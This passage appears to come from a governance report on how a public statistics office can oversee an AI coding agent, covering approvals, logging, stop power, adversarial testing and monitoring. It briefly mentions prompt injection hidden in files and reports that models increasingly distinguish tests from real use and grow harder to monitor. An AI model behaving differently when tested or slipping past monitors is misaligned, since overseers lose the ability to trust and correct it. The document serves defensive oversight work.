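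But these units got involved only at particular moments, such as when a project started or began to use a new kind of data, and oversight generally ended once they had approved a system. Officials often described the relationship as adversarial, and some reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance units. An official who does that with an agent might leave out the permissions that the security unit most needs to see.

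Occasional approval works for a system that rarely changes, but not for an agent that acts all day. If our coding agent takes 300 actions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 25 hours. The office could instead require approval only when the agent changes a production program or sends data outside. With six such actions a day, the reviews would take half an hour.

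Schmitz and colleagues want to give much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, because their staff know what the work should look like. Central units would still coordinate, test and audit. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams of technical, legal and operational staff reported more successful projects. The evidence is thin, since all six interviewees were officials from a course that Schmitz coordinated. They also described oversight of digital projects in general, so the conclusions about agents are partly the researchers' inference.

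Schmitz and colleagues build on two earlier proposals for governing agents. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommend limiting what an agent can do, requiring approval for important actions, making its actions traceable to a responsible person and being able to switch it off. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examine agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An office can test each of these measures in an afternoon.

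| Subject | What the proposals ask for | A test for our coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People can tell which agent acted and who is responsible for it | Pick one of last week's edits and name the agent and the programmer behind it |
| Access rights | The agent has limited powers and needs approval for important actions | Tell it to open a survey file that it doesn't need |
| Logs | The office keeps a record of what the agent did and which tools it used | Reconstruct one day's work from the log alone |
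| Power to stop | A person can interrupt the agent at any time | Stop it halfway through a task and look for anything it started that is still running |

Neither proposal is binding. The EU AI Act does require high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let the person overseeing them interrupt them. Deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But these duties have not begun to apply and would not cover our coding agent.

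### Skills that compliance programmes rarely build

AI rules mostly require tests of whether a system does its job under normal conditions. In adversarial testing, a tester tries to make the system fail, for example by hiding instructions in a file that a coding agent will read. The inventory helps the tester choose a target, but the tester also has to think of attacks that nobody has written down.

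A supplier might report that its model resists 99% of such attacks. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Buyers therefore need staff who can judge a supplier's safety evidence. These staff should ask how many attempts the testers made, whether the testers changed their approach after each failure, and whether the model had the same tools and permissions as it will have in the office. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so staff should also ask how the model behaved during the tests.

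Since testing beforehand can miss dangerous behaviour, an office also has to watch its systems while they run. This is difficult even with a good monitoring program. If our agent takes 300 actions on each of 250 working days, a program that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise 750 false alarms a year, and there may be only one real attack. A programmer who has checked hundreds of false alarms could easily dismiss the real one, so the office should occasionally stage a harmless attack, much as it plants wrong codes to test the clerks.

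The most advanced models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An office that can't be sure of noticing a bad action should limit the damage by giving the agent fewer permissions, which it can do without understanding the model.

Finally, people need to practise responding to an incident. HHS employees lost work when Claude disappeared, and a rehearsal would probably have revealed that they had no quick way to save it. Twice a year, on an ordinary morning, our office could announce that one of its models is compromised and time how long staff take to cut off the tools that use it and restore a clean copy of the programs. The exercise should include the person who decides whether to delay the inflation figures, because in a real incident that decision could hold up everyone else.
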